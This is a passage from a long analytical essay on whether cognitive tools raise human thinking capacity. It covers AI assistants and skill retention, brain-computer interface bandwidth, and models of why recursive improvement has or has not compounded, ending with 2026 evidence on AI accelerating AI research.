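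People build a skill by doing the thinking it requires. An aid can remove that practice by supplying the answer, or add to it by prompting or correcting the learner. Ellington's pupils kept doing written arithmetic, so using calculators did little harm to their skills. The Turkish pupils who asked for answers missed much of the practice they were meant to get.

Chess computers fit this account well because a player who trains against one still has to choose every move. Yao cites research showing that training with them raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players, even though computers were banned in contests. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, found that AI-written help with mathematics problems produced learning gains of 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for people with no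 help. Better tutoring does not always produce large gains, however. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built AI into a programme in which pupils had to master each step, and found only marginally significant gains on a delayed test, mostly on material the pupils had practised.

The call-centre result complicates this, because the workers' assistant did supply answers. But they had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, so they saw hundreds of good replies. The most successful developers in Shen and Tamkin's study also began with finished code. People can learn from an answer by studying it. This may be easier for experts because they can see why the answer is good, which would explain the senior lawyers' advantage.

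Yao looked for the same division among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. He could not see who used AI, so he relied on likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6 percent of the average gain. The slowdown did not appear among those who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. They may use AI to support their practice, or they may solve problems at the first attempt because they are good.

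The final tests in these experiments covered fractions, code libraries, polyps and patents. They show that people gained or lost particular skills, but give no reason to think an assistant raised or lowered a basic capacity such as working memory.

### When the tool is always at hand

One reply is that unaided skill no longer matters much, because most people will always have a calculator in their pocket. Anthony Ralston argued in a publication of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics that schools should stop teaching pencil-and-paper arithmetic altogether. By the same reasoning, the Turkish exam tested a skill pupils would seldom need, and the practice sessions, in which the AI groups scored far better, were closer to real life.

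Yao accepts that losing routine skills would look harmless if AI were always available and reliable, but he argues that people need those skills when the tool is missing or makes mistakes. In one experiment he cites, consultants using GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct solution. His objection is now somewhat weaker, at least for school mathematics. The chatbot in the Turkish classrooms got about half its answers wrong, while AI systems in 2026 have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

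Having a good tool also doesn't guarantee using it well. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors working through written cases scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors would have done better to trust the AI more, which takes a different kind of judgement. For tasks like this, the result weakens the case for keeping up unaided skill in order to check the machine.

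The argument from availability is strongest for skills that people want only for their results, such as long division, and weaker for skills that other skills build on. A pupil who can solve any fraction problem with a phone may never need to add fractions by hand as an adult, but will find algebra hard to follow without having learned how.

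## Brain-computer interfaces and human bandwidth

A person using a chatbot has to type or speak a request and then read or listen to the answer. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, thinks this exchange is so slow that it holds people back. Engelbart's mouse and keyset made computer input faster but still relied on the hands. Musk wants to bypass them with a brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it without using muscles or senses.

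In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk estimates that people communicate less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He thinks that dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI system, which might exchange trillions of bits per second. He hopes that implants with more electrodes will reach 100 or 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years. In an earlier talk reported by Dezeen, he put speech and typing at 10 bits per second and said that output was the main problem.

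### Measuring people in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing among eight takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and choosing among N takes log₂ N bits. When some possibilities are likelier than others, the average information is the entropy, H:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possibility. A fair coin gives one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time gives only 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

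English text is also full of characters that are no surprise. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters per word is 10 characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.8 bits and the typist would produce 48 bits per second. But a reader who has got as far as "bandwid" can guess the next two letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries only about one bit per character, so the typist's rate is

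120 × 5 ÷ 60 × 1 = 10 bits per second

The same method makes Musk's daily average plausible. At five bits per word, a person would have to produce about 17,000 words a day to average one bit per second, which means talking for nearly two hours without a break. But the average includes the hours when people are asleep or silent, and a channel's speed can limit them only while they use it.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects estimates for many other activities. The first three rows of the table come from record-holders.

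| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 2²²⁶ possible orders in 12.7 seconds | 17.7 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | Reaction times with different numbers of lights | about 5 |
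| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Reading English | Letters covered by each eye movement | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | Half-second views | 30–50 |

Most of these rates are within a factor of two or three of 10 bits per second. Slow fingers can't explain the results for cards and cubes, because the contestants hardly need to move while they take in the information. The need to remember it probably doesn't explain them either, because card memorizers were faster than cubers even though they had to wait five minutes before recalling the deck, while cubers needed to remember for only a few seconds.

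The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister calculate that each colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has about six million of them. Together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, more than 100 million times the typist's output. Zheng and Meister consider the size of this gap unexplained.

Their estimates count only differences that matter to a task. Hitting a key harder, for example, adds nothing because it types the same letter. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. This is a reasonable objection to 10 bits per second as a limit on the whole nervous system, but it gives less support to Musk's argument,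 which is about ideas and instructions rather than body position.

### Why speech can come out at 39 bits per second

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found a higher figure for speech, about 39 bits per second on average. They recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages and measured how many syllables they spoke per second. They estimated the information in each language's syllables from separate collections of written text, and it ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8 in Vietnamese. As CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains, 5 bits corresponds to guessing among 32 possible syllables and 8 bits to guessing among 256. People spoke faster in languages whose syllables carried less information.

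Zheng and Meister's method gives only 13 bits per second for English spoken at 160 words a minute. This is lower than Coupé and colleagues' estimate partly because the speech is slower. Their speakers averaged 6.6 syllables a second, excluding pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. If an English word has about one and a half syllables, 160 words a minute is only 4 syllables a second.

The rest comes from different assumptions about how much a listener can predict. Coupé and colleagues accounted for the previous syllable in the same word, which leaves about 5.9 bits per syllable on average. Shannon's figure of one bit per character also accounts for what people can guess from grammar and meaning, and equals about 3.3 bits per syllable.

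6.6 × 5.9 ≈ 39 bits per second

4 × 3.3 ≈ 13 bits per second

The first method was designed to compare languages and is suitable for that. The second is better for judging Musk's claim, because a listener or computer can fill in whatever is predictable. But both figures are tiny compared with the million bits per second he hopes for.

### From neural signals to words

Speech implants use electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, to pick up the signals that occur when a person tries to talk, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. The implants do not read silent thoughts. In people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the signals for attempted speech may continue after the muscles have stopped responding.

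*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, by Card and colleagues (2024), describes a system with four arrays of 64 electrodes each. A machine-learning program called a decoder has learned which patterns of brain activity go with which speech sounds. Every 80 milliseconds, it uses the electrodes' signals to predict which sound the user is trying to make. Language models then turn the string of sounds into the most probable words. If the decoder cannot tell a "t" from a "p", for example, the language models will choose "a cup of tea" over "a cup of pea". At the end of the sentence, a synthetic version of the user's own voice reads it out.

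English is predictable, so the language model can correct the decoder's errors, and each character carries only about one bit of information. The user has to supply only the information that the model can't predict.

### Results up to late 2026

The first implant in the table below decoded imagined handwriting. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett and colleagues reported the first system to decode speech from a large vocabulary. A faster system with a much smaller vocabulary appeared in the same issue of *Nature*, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Each result comes from one patient, and the two from the University of California, Davis, come from the same man. The last column assumes five characters per word and one bit per character, and ignores errors.

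| Implant | Words per minute | Errors | Vocabulary | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2021 | 18 | about 6% of characters | any spelling | 1.5 |
| Speech, Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% of words | 125,000 words | 5.2 |
| Speech, smaller vocabulary, 2023 | 78 | about 25% of words | 1,024 words | 6.5 |
| Speech, UC Davis, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% of words | 125,000 words | 2.7 |
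| Speech, UC Davis, 2026 | 56 | about 1% of words in controlled tests | large | 4.7 |
| Speech, Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% of words | 125,000 words | 6.3 |

Using the same conversion as for typing, the 62 words a minute come to about 5.2 bits per second (62 × 5 ÷ 60). But nearly a quarter of those words were wrong. Counting only the correct ones leaves 47 words a minute, or just under 4 bits per second, and even this overestimates the rate because the reader does not know which words to ignore. Since 2023, accuracy has improved more than speed. The fastest implants are about twice as fast as typing on a smartphone (36 words a minute) and half as fast as ordinary conversation (160 words a minute).

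The 2026 UC Davis result is the most impressive because it comes from everyday life. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and was able to work full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). The system also let him move a cursor and use a computer (UC Davis Health, 2026). He produced more than 1.9 million words at about 56 words a minute (*Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis*, 2026).

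At that speed, 1.9 million words take about 565 hours, or 15 percent of the time he used the system. He presumably spent much of the rest listening, reading, thinking or using the cursor. A faster decoder would have made his conversations easier, but it could have saved him at most 565 hours.

In November 2026 the UC Davis team reported turning brain signals into a voice without going through text. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) gives the delay as 10 milliseconds, short enough for users to hear themselves as they speak. A woman trained as a singer sang a scale. Listeners could understand 94 percent of the words, but that figure came from reanalysing earlier data, and outside experts still wanted a real-time test.

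Companies have also announced results. Paradromics (2026) said in September that the first person with its fully implanted device had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. Neuralink announced its 75 words a minute in October. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the participant reached this speed in the first week, but that the company did not describe the test or give separate results for text and voice. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people in the trial, which is mainly meant to check for harm over 12 months. To reach a million bits per second, the company would need a speed about 160,000 times higher than 75 words a minute.

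### Whether the channel or the thinking is slow

None of these implants has been faster than a healthy speaker. That alone does not refute Musk, because the technology is young and still improving. A more serious objection is that people may have no more information to send, even if implants become faster.

Zheng and Meister call the belief that our inner life runs much faster than our speech "the Musk illusion". People think one thought at a time, but because the next could be any of a thousand, they may feel as if they are thinking them all at once. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, although examining many in parallel would give them an enormous advantage. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

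Their argument works best for original thought. A 1,000-word essay takes a little over eight minutes to type at 120 words a minute, so if the writer spent two hours on it, an infinitely fast connection to the computer would save about 7 percent of the time. The argument is weaker for copying, because people can read 28 to 45 characters a second but type only about 10. An implant might in principle make copying three or four times faster, but computers can already copy text without human help.

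Musk replies that much of the brain's work in conversation goes into compressing a concept into a few syllables, which the listener then has to expand into something like the original. An implant that transmitted the concept itself might save both people that work. This assumes that the concept is complete before the speaker looks for words, but people often work out what they think by trying to say it. Musk accepts that compression may be useful because it forces people to pick out what matters, and he expects faster communication to be more verbose. If so, the number of ideas people exchange would grow by less than the number of bits, even if the bits increased a thousandfold.

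Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that the measurements behind the figure of 10 bits per second all come from people using ordinary bodies for ordinary tasks, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that no existing channel carries. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from better implants, because a person has to decide which of the decoded signals to express. The brain can activate several candidate words before settling on one. An implant that detects more of these candidates gives its user more to confirm or reject, and eventually checking them takes longer than decoding them.

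In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts that behaviour is limited to 10 to 50 bits per second, but argues that implants still need to record far more than that. He compares them to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture even though the number plate contains only a few characters. He also argues that people want rich experience as well as efficient communication, and that nobody who can see would exchange sight for a spoken description. His company is developing high-data-rate implants and hopes to profit from them, but he is right on both points. Neither is a reason to think an implant would make a healthy person think faster.

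### Bostrom's objection and three replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had applied the same objection to input in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The eyes already send information to the brain at a very high rate, and much of the cortex interprets it. Bostrom argued that extracting meaning is the slow step, so sending more information would not help unless the brain also became better at making sense of it. He added that brain surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, while a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen and a keyboard.

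One reply is that an implant could write useful signals straight into the brain. Musk described plans for a device, Blindsight, that would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people, and thought it might eventually provide better vision than healthy eyes. But Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on an older approach, retinal implants, all the patients remained legally blind. Work on touch has had more success, and Jiang cites an experiment in which artificial touch signals improved a person's control of a robotic arm.

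Writing a skill into the brain would be much harder than writing in a sensation. A pianist's brain activity is adapted to that pianist's hands, hearing and habits, so Jiang doubts that copying it into someone else would produce another pianist. An implant might still help a learner notice and correct errors sooner. Jiang leaves open whether one could write in facts or abstract ideas, which matter more for scientific work than playing the piano.

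A second reply is to connect brains to each other. Musk imagines people with implants communicating 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster than they can talk, which would matter most to groups whose members spend much of their time explaining things to one another. Bostrom objects that each brain develops its own way of representing complex ideas, so brains have no common format for sending them. Language provides one, but it is slow. A link without language would need something to translate between two brains, and Bostrom thought building that translator might be as hard as building human-level AI. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2014, but a computer that could do the translation might also be able to do much of the thinking.

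The third reply is that the brain could learn to use an implant, especially one received in early childhood, much as infants learn to interpret signals from their eyes. Learning to read shows that even adult brains can adapt to an artificial kind of input. Bostrom asked why this would require surgery, since a screen could show the same patterns to the eye and the brain could learn to interpret them.

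There is also reason to doubt that more input in childhood would produce faster thinking. Every sighted child already takes in around a billion bits per second, yet still becomes an adult who types, speaks and plays games at about ten bits per second. But nobody has grown up with an additional way of getting information out of the brain, so we do not know whether years of using one would change how quickly a person forms thoughts.

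### What would settle the question

The simplest evidence would be a person who communicates faster through an implant than healthy people can by speaking or typing. Paralysed patients could provide it, since Musk says Neuralink intends to give them a higher data rate than healthy people have. If speeds level off near 160 words a minute even as companies add electrodes and reduce errors, that would suggest the limit is in the brain. If they reach several times that rate, at least part of the limit was in the mouth and hands.

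Researchers measuring an implant's bandwidth would need to exclude what a language model adds. If a user selects "decline politely" and the model writes 300 words, the model has supplied nearly all of the 1,500 bits. A better test would ask people to report things a model can't predict, such as the order of a shuffled deck, and compare the implant with the same person's voice or hands where they still work. This would measure how fast the implant transmits information, but not whether it helps anyone compose an argument sooner, so a second test should have people write something original.

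A much faster channel does not necessarily improve the mind that uses it. Harrell's implant restored an ability of great value to him, but it fails the removal test because he cannot speak at that speed without it. To show that an implant increases basic capacity, researchers would need to find that users hold more in working memory or solve unfamiliar problems better, preferably with the device switched off. The speech trials instead measured what their patients needed, which was safety and communication.

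## Why the gains did not compound explosively

The table shows how each of the ten cases does on the four tests: whether the gain survives without the tool (removal), extends to other tasks (transfer), raises a general limit of the mind (capacity) and helps produce the next gain (reinvestment).

| Case | Removal | Transfer | Capacity | Reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Yes, for practised skills | To closely related tasks | No sign | Yes, where people keep and criticize texts |
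| Learning to read | Yes | To listening and grammar | Not shown | Indirect, through what people read |
| Numerals and algebra | Partly | Untested | No sign | Yes |
| Mental abacus | Yes | Little beyond arithmetic | Disputed, probably not | No sign |
| Inherited thinking skills | Yes | Broad, on Heyes's account | Not shown | Yes, but slow |
| Schooling and IQ scores | Yes | To some unfamiliar puzzles | Not shown | Possible, but levels off |
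| Engelbart's system | Mostly not | Untested | Not attempted | Yes, but weak |
| Computer-assisted proof | Only for proofs people understand | Untested | No sign | Strong |
| Calculators, search engines and AI assistants | Mixed | Little tested | No sign | Strong where AI helps to build AI |
| Brain-computer interfaces | No | Untested | Untested | None so far |

No case clearly passes the capacity test. The closest are readers' better memory for spoken items and abacus pupils' better scores on one visual memory task, but both have narrower explanations.

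The cases differ most on reinvestment, which depends heavily on where the gain ends up. Skill at reading or mental calculation is in one person's head, and anyone else needs lessons and practice to acquire it. A theorem in Lean's library is on a server, so anyone can use it in another proof the same day. Most of the compounding has therefore happened outside people's heads, as Chollet said. Four limits probably explain much of why it has produced fairly steady growth and no explosion: basic capacities stay fixed, each child must learn everything again, tools speed up only part of the work, and people exchange ideas slowly.

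### The same brain in every round

People used earlier gains in thinking to make further ones, but they always had to do so with the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky stressed this limit, which is the first reason the gains did not compound explosively.

Chollet doubted that a better brain would make much difference. If it did, he argued, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would take over the world. Yudkowsky replied, in an essay published by MIRI, that people's brains are too alike to test this. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the combination. Complex mental machinery must therefore be present in nearly everyone who has evolved it, and even Einstein had a version of the standard brain. This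 is a good reason not to treat the cleverest human as the limit of what is possible, but it doesn't show how much a brain a hundred times larger would achieve.

The second reason is that children are not born with their parents' knowledge. Chollet pointed out that as science grows, researchers need longer training and end up working in narrower fields. Someone who starts research at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 working years, and five more years of training would take away an eighth of them. Better notation and textbooks make learning faster, and a pupil can now learn the quadratic formula in an afternoon, but even a perfect textbook takes time to read.

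### Tools that speed up part of the work

The third brake can be put as a formula. Suppose a job takes one hour, and a tool makes a share p of it s times faster. The rest of the job still takes 1 − p hours and the helped part takes p/s hours, so

total speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows the total speed-up for several values.

| Share of the work helped | Helped part 10 times faster | Helped part 100 times faster | Helped part takes no time |
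|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 85% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The second row uses Licklider's estimate that preparation took up 85 percent of his thinking time. A machine that made the preparation ten times as fast would make him 4.3 times as fast overall, and no machine that helped only with preparation could make him more than 6.7 times as fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI. If nine-tenths of the processes in an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast.

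Speeding up one part of the work also makes the rest more important. Once Licklider's preparation was ten times faster, the other 15 percent of the original work would fill 64 percent of his shortened day. Doubling the speed of preparation again would raise the overall speedup from 4.3 times to 5.2, while doubling the speed of everything else would raise it to 6.3. Inventors therefore have good reason to work on the tasks their tools don't yet help with. For most of history, these included judging results and thinking of new ideas, which no tool could do for them.

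The formula assumes that people keep doing the same job. If a graph takes seconds to plot, a scientist may plot hundreds that would not have been worth an afternoon of an assistant's time, and one of them may matter more than all the time saved. The formula's bound applies to how much faster someone can finish a fixed list of tasks and does not limit the value of new tasks. Engelbart's team was counting on such changes in the work people did.

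### The cost of working together

People can get around the limits of one brain by working in groups, but groups work less efficiently than their size suggests. Yudkowsky's example is Kasparov against the World, a chess game that Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. Kasparov won, although the other side had thousands of times as much brain tissue. Yudkowsky attributes this to how little information people can pass to one another by speaking.

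One game is weak evidence, particularly when the lone player was the best in the world. Choosing a chess move is also hard to divide into parts. Tao's project on algebraic laws went much better because its questions were separate and Lean could check each answer, so the participants had little need to persuade one another. This limit is probably strongest where solving a problem requires one person to consider many facts together.

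Chollet thought that a larger brain would face a similar slowdown, because smarter parts would be harder to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that, by the same argument, humans couldn't be much cleverer than chimpanzees.

Economists' models of research account for the effort lost in working together. Ord describes one by Charles Jones, in which output depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ (lambda) no greater than 1. λ can be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating it. If λ were 0.5, a field would need four times as many people to double its output. Returns diminish faster in Henrich's model of skills, where having ten times as many learners adds only a fixed amount to each generation's gain.

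### When tools help to make tools

The reinvestment factor k followed the gains from a single push. To follow a stock of tools that people keep adding to, let T be the size of the stock and suppose that it grows at the rate

dT/dt = cT^m

Here c sets the initial pace, and m says how strongly tools help to make tools. If m is 0, existing tools don't help and growth is linear. If m is 1, doubling the stock doubles the rate at which people add to it, which gives exponential growth. Above 1, doubling the stock more than doubles that rate. Starting from T = 1, the solution is T = e^(ct) when m is 1, and otherwise

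T = (1 + (1 − m)ct)^(1/(1 − m))

The table uses c = 0.02 a year.

| m | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 2.25 | 3.61 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.72 | 6.05 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 4.00 | 100 | unbounded |

After ten years the four stocks are almost the same size. For m = 1.5 the stock becomes infinite at t = 2/c, which is 100 years here. If c were 0.0002, it would take 10,000 years, and the stock would only quadruple in the first 5,000. Growth can therefore be slow for millennia even if m is high enough to lead eventually to an explosion. This weakens Chollet's argument from the length of the record, but it gives no reason to think that m is above 1.

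No real stock of tools becomes infinite, so when a model predicts infinity, Ord explains, something it leaves out will take over before then. One factor this model omits is the time it takes to put an improvement to use. Suppose people could benefit from a larger stock only once every 25 years, when a new generation had learned to use it. With m = 1.5 and c = 0.02, the stock would be 1.5 after 25 years, 2.4 after 50, 4.3 after 75 and 8.8 after a century. Ord proves more generally that if each round takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite by any fixed date.

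For much of the past, m may in effect have been above 1. Ord cites research by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years, population and the economy grew faster when there were more people. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology could feed more people. Thorstad recalls a well-known model from 1960 that extended this trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Prosperity no longer led to larger families, so better technology no longer led to more inventors.

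In Jones's model, that link is essential. New ideas arrive at a rate proportional to

L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers, A is the existing technology, and β (beta) measures how much harder each further idea is to find. If L stays constant, m is 1 − β, which is less than 1, and growth is slower than exponential. On this account, technology has grown exponentially because the number of researchers has also grown, and the tools alone would not have kept up the pace.

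### Chollet and Yudkowsky on bottlenecks

Chollet maintained that civilization's self-improvement had produced only linear progress. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, mathematics was advancing barely faster than in 1920, and medicine had been improving at a steady rate for decades. He thought self-improving systems in general behave this way, because when one part improves, other parts become bottlenecks, returns diminish, and opposing processes arise. He wrote that no real system keeps growing by a constant factor.

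Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has kept growing exponentially, which means that every necessary input must either have kept up or have been replaced. He argued that people look for ways round bottlenecks, which is why the economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. In his 2013 paper, he contrasted this with the Chicago pile, where the uranium did nothing to push the neutron-absorbing rod back out.

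World output is a good counterexample to Chollet's general rule, but it doesn't measure problem-solving ability. Output also grows when there are more workers or more machines of the same kind. And exponential growth at a few percent a year is far from an explosion. In his paper, Yudkowsky treats the world economy as a case of k slightly above 1, which he calls "intelligence combustion" to distinguish it from a fizzle and an explosion.

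The two men disagreed less about recent science. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that it had been advancing linearly, but blamed badly run institutions and perhaps a limited supply of physics left to discover. The claim about mathematics is now out of date, because AI systems settled several of the field's best-known problems in 2026.

Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which each 400-point gain multiplies a program's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by those odds. There is no agreed unit for progress in physics, so we can't tell from Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries whether that progress was linear or exponential.

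Yudkowsky's most direct reply concerns the speed of thought. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who could do no new experiments in physics or biology, and he guessed that AI progress might then be 50 times faster. By the formula for partial speed-ups, thinking would have to make up 98 percent of the work, which seems too high. But Yudkowsky assumed that the researchers would switch to smaller experiments that finished sooner, and the formula does not allow for that. If brains were never a significant bottleneck, as Chollet claims, there would be almost no speed-up, which is much harder to believe than Yudkowsky's guess.

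Yudkowsky also argued that having to teach every child from scratch limits brains but not machines, whose knowledge can be copied. Some machines may not even need accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, surpassed all human players within three days. This method suits Go because a program can play millions of games, each with a clear winner. Many scientific questions need experiments that take weeks, so AlphaGo Zero's success does not show that machines can skip human teaching in every field.

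### Harder ideas and slower companies

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, because the easy discoveries are made first and the harder ones are left. Each billion dollars of US drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end a given amount of research achieved only an eighteenth as much, so companies had to spend far more to keep up that pace.

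In Thorstad's view, better researchers can't escape this problem, because it comes from the supply of ideas. He allows that AI would more easily master a large body of knowledge, and that the difficulty of doing so is one reason human research has become less productive. He also stresses physical limits. The transistors in the best chips were already about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

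Thorstad's other main argument is that huge increases in computing power have brought modest gains in performance. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, in which computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Ord's point about scales also applies to the two games, because the survey used Elo ratings for them, but it is a weaker objection to the other three.

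In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding emphasizes how many other things a self-improving system needs. The essay quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 called Intel a self-improving superintelligence because it uses its chips to design better ones. Yet Intel's growth had slowed, as had Google's. Vinding adds that even if a million times as many agents were suddenly writing AI software, the supply of chips and energy would soon limit them. Whether intelligence can grow explosively would then depend on whether the whole economy can.

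A company's growth is a poor measure of this loop. Intel's sales depend on how many chips the world wants to buy, so sales growth can slow while the chips keep improving as fast as before. Vinding's point about inputs is stronger, and it would hold even if AI systems took over all the programming. But an economy can grow faster than it does now. Vinding accepts that the world economy's growth rate has jumped before, and is sceptical of another jump mainly because of recent trends in growth and hardware.

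Diminishing returns could in principle stop a self-improving AI almost at once. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that improves by only log w when it puts in an amount of work w. If w is 100, the first gain is 4.61 (using natural logarithms). Adding this to the work and trying again gives 4.65, and further rounds make almost no difference. He doubts that improving a mind is like this, because natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

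Yudkowsky himself calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large. If it is roughly right, better brains did not become drastically harder to find over that period. But natural selection does not use the brains it produces to design the next ones, so the comparison is evidence about how difficult the improvements were, not how fast a mind could make them.

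### Which brakes would bind an AI

The four brakes would affect AI systems very differently.

| Brake | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacities | Nobody has been able to enlarge the brain | Developers can build larger models and change their algorithms |
| Repeated learning | Every child starts again | Copying a trained model is quick, but training a new one can take months |
| Partial speed-up | Invention and judgement remained slow | Experiments, chips and energy remain slow |
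| Slow exchange | Speech carries little information | Copies can share files and notes quickly, but may still duplicate work |

Jones's equation shows why removing the first two brakes could matter so much. The number of human researchers grows only as fast as societies can raise and train them. With AI, a more efficient program lets the same computers run more researchers, so L rises along with A. Ord shows that m then becomes 1 + λ − β, compared with 1 − β for a fixed number of people. Growth with AI would therefore be faster than exponential whenever λ was greater than β. For example, if λ were 0.75 and β were 0.5, m would be 0.5 for a fixed number of people and 1.25 for AI.

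The best answer to Thorstad's argument about the pond is that even if ideas may get harder to find for AI at exactly the same rate as for people, progress may still accelerate because each idea makes more searchers possible. Thorstad could reply that λ and β won't stay the same, and that any advantage has to last through many rounds. Ord also notes that the equation describes more researchers of the same quality, so it models an explosion of labour and not of intelligence.

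Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes from such a model that AI could overcome diminishing returns and become dramatically better within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. Limited computing power restricts how many experiments AI systems can run at once, and each new generation of models could take months to train. Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress but thinks there are plausible ways around them.

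Training an AI model is the nearest equivalent to raising a child, but even if each model took three months, a company would complete four rounds a year.

### Evidence from AI research in 2026

Until recently, this part of the argument relied on models. The best direct evidence is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimates. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

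The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Even so, this is the clearest case so far of a cognitive tool speeding up the work of improving it.

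It is also a clear case of a partial speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working for overall progress to double:

1. Models improve through both more computing power in training and better software. If only the software is improving faster, its pace must have more than doubled, to perhaps two to three times what it was.
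2. Better software takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If the two inputs matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about ten times.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, saying AI made them about 12 times as productive, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Under the formula for partial speed-ups, a tenfold gain would double the total if AI were helping with 56 percent of the work.

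Another analysis gives computing power more of the credit. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

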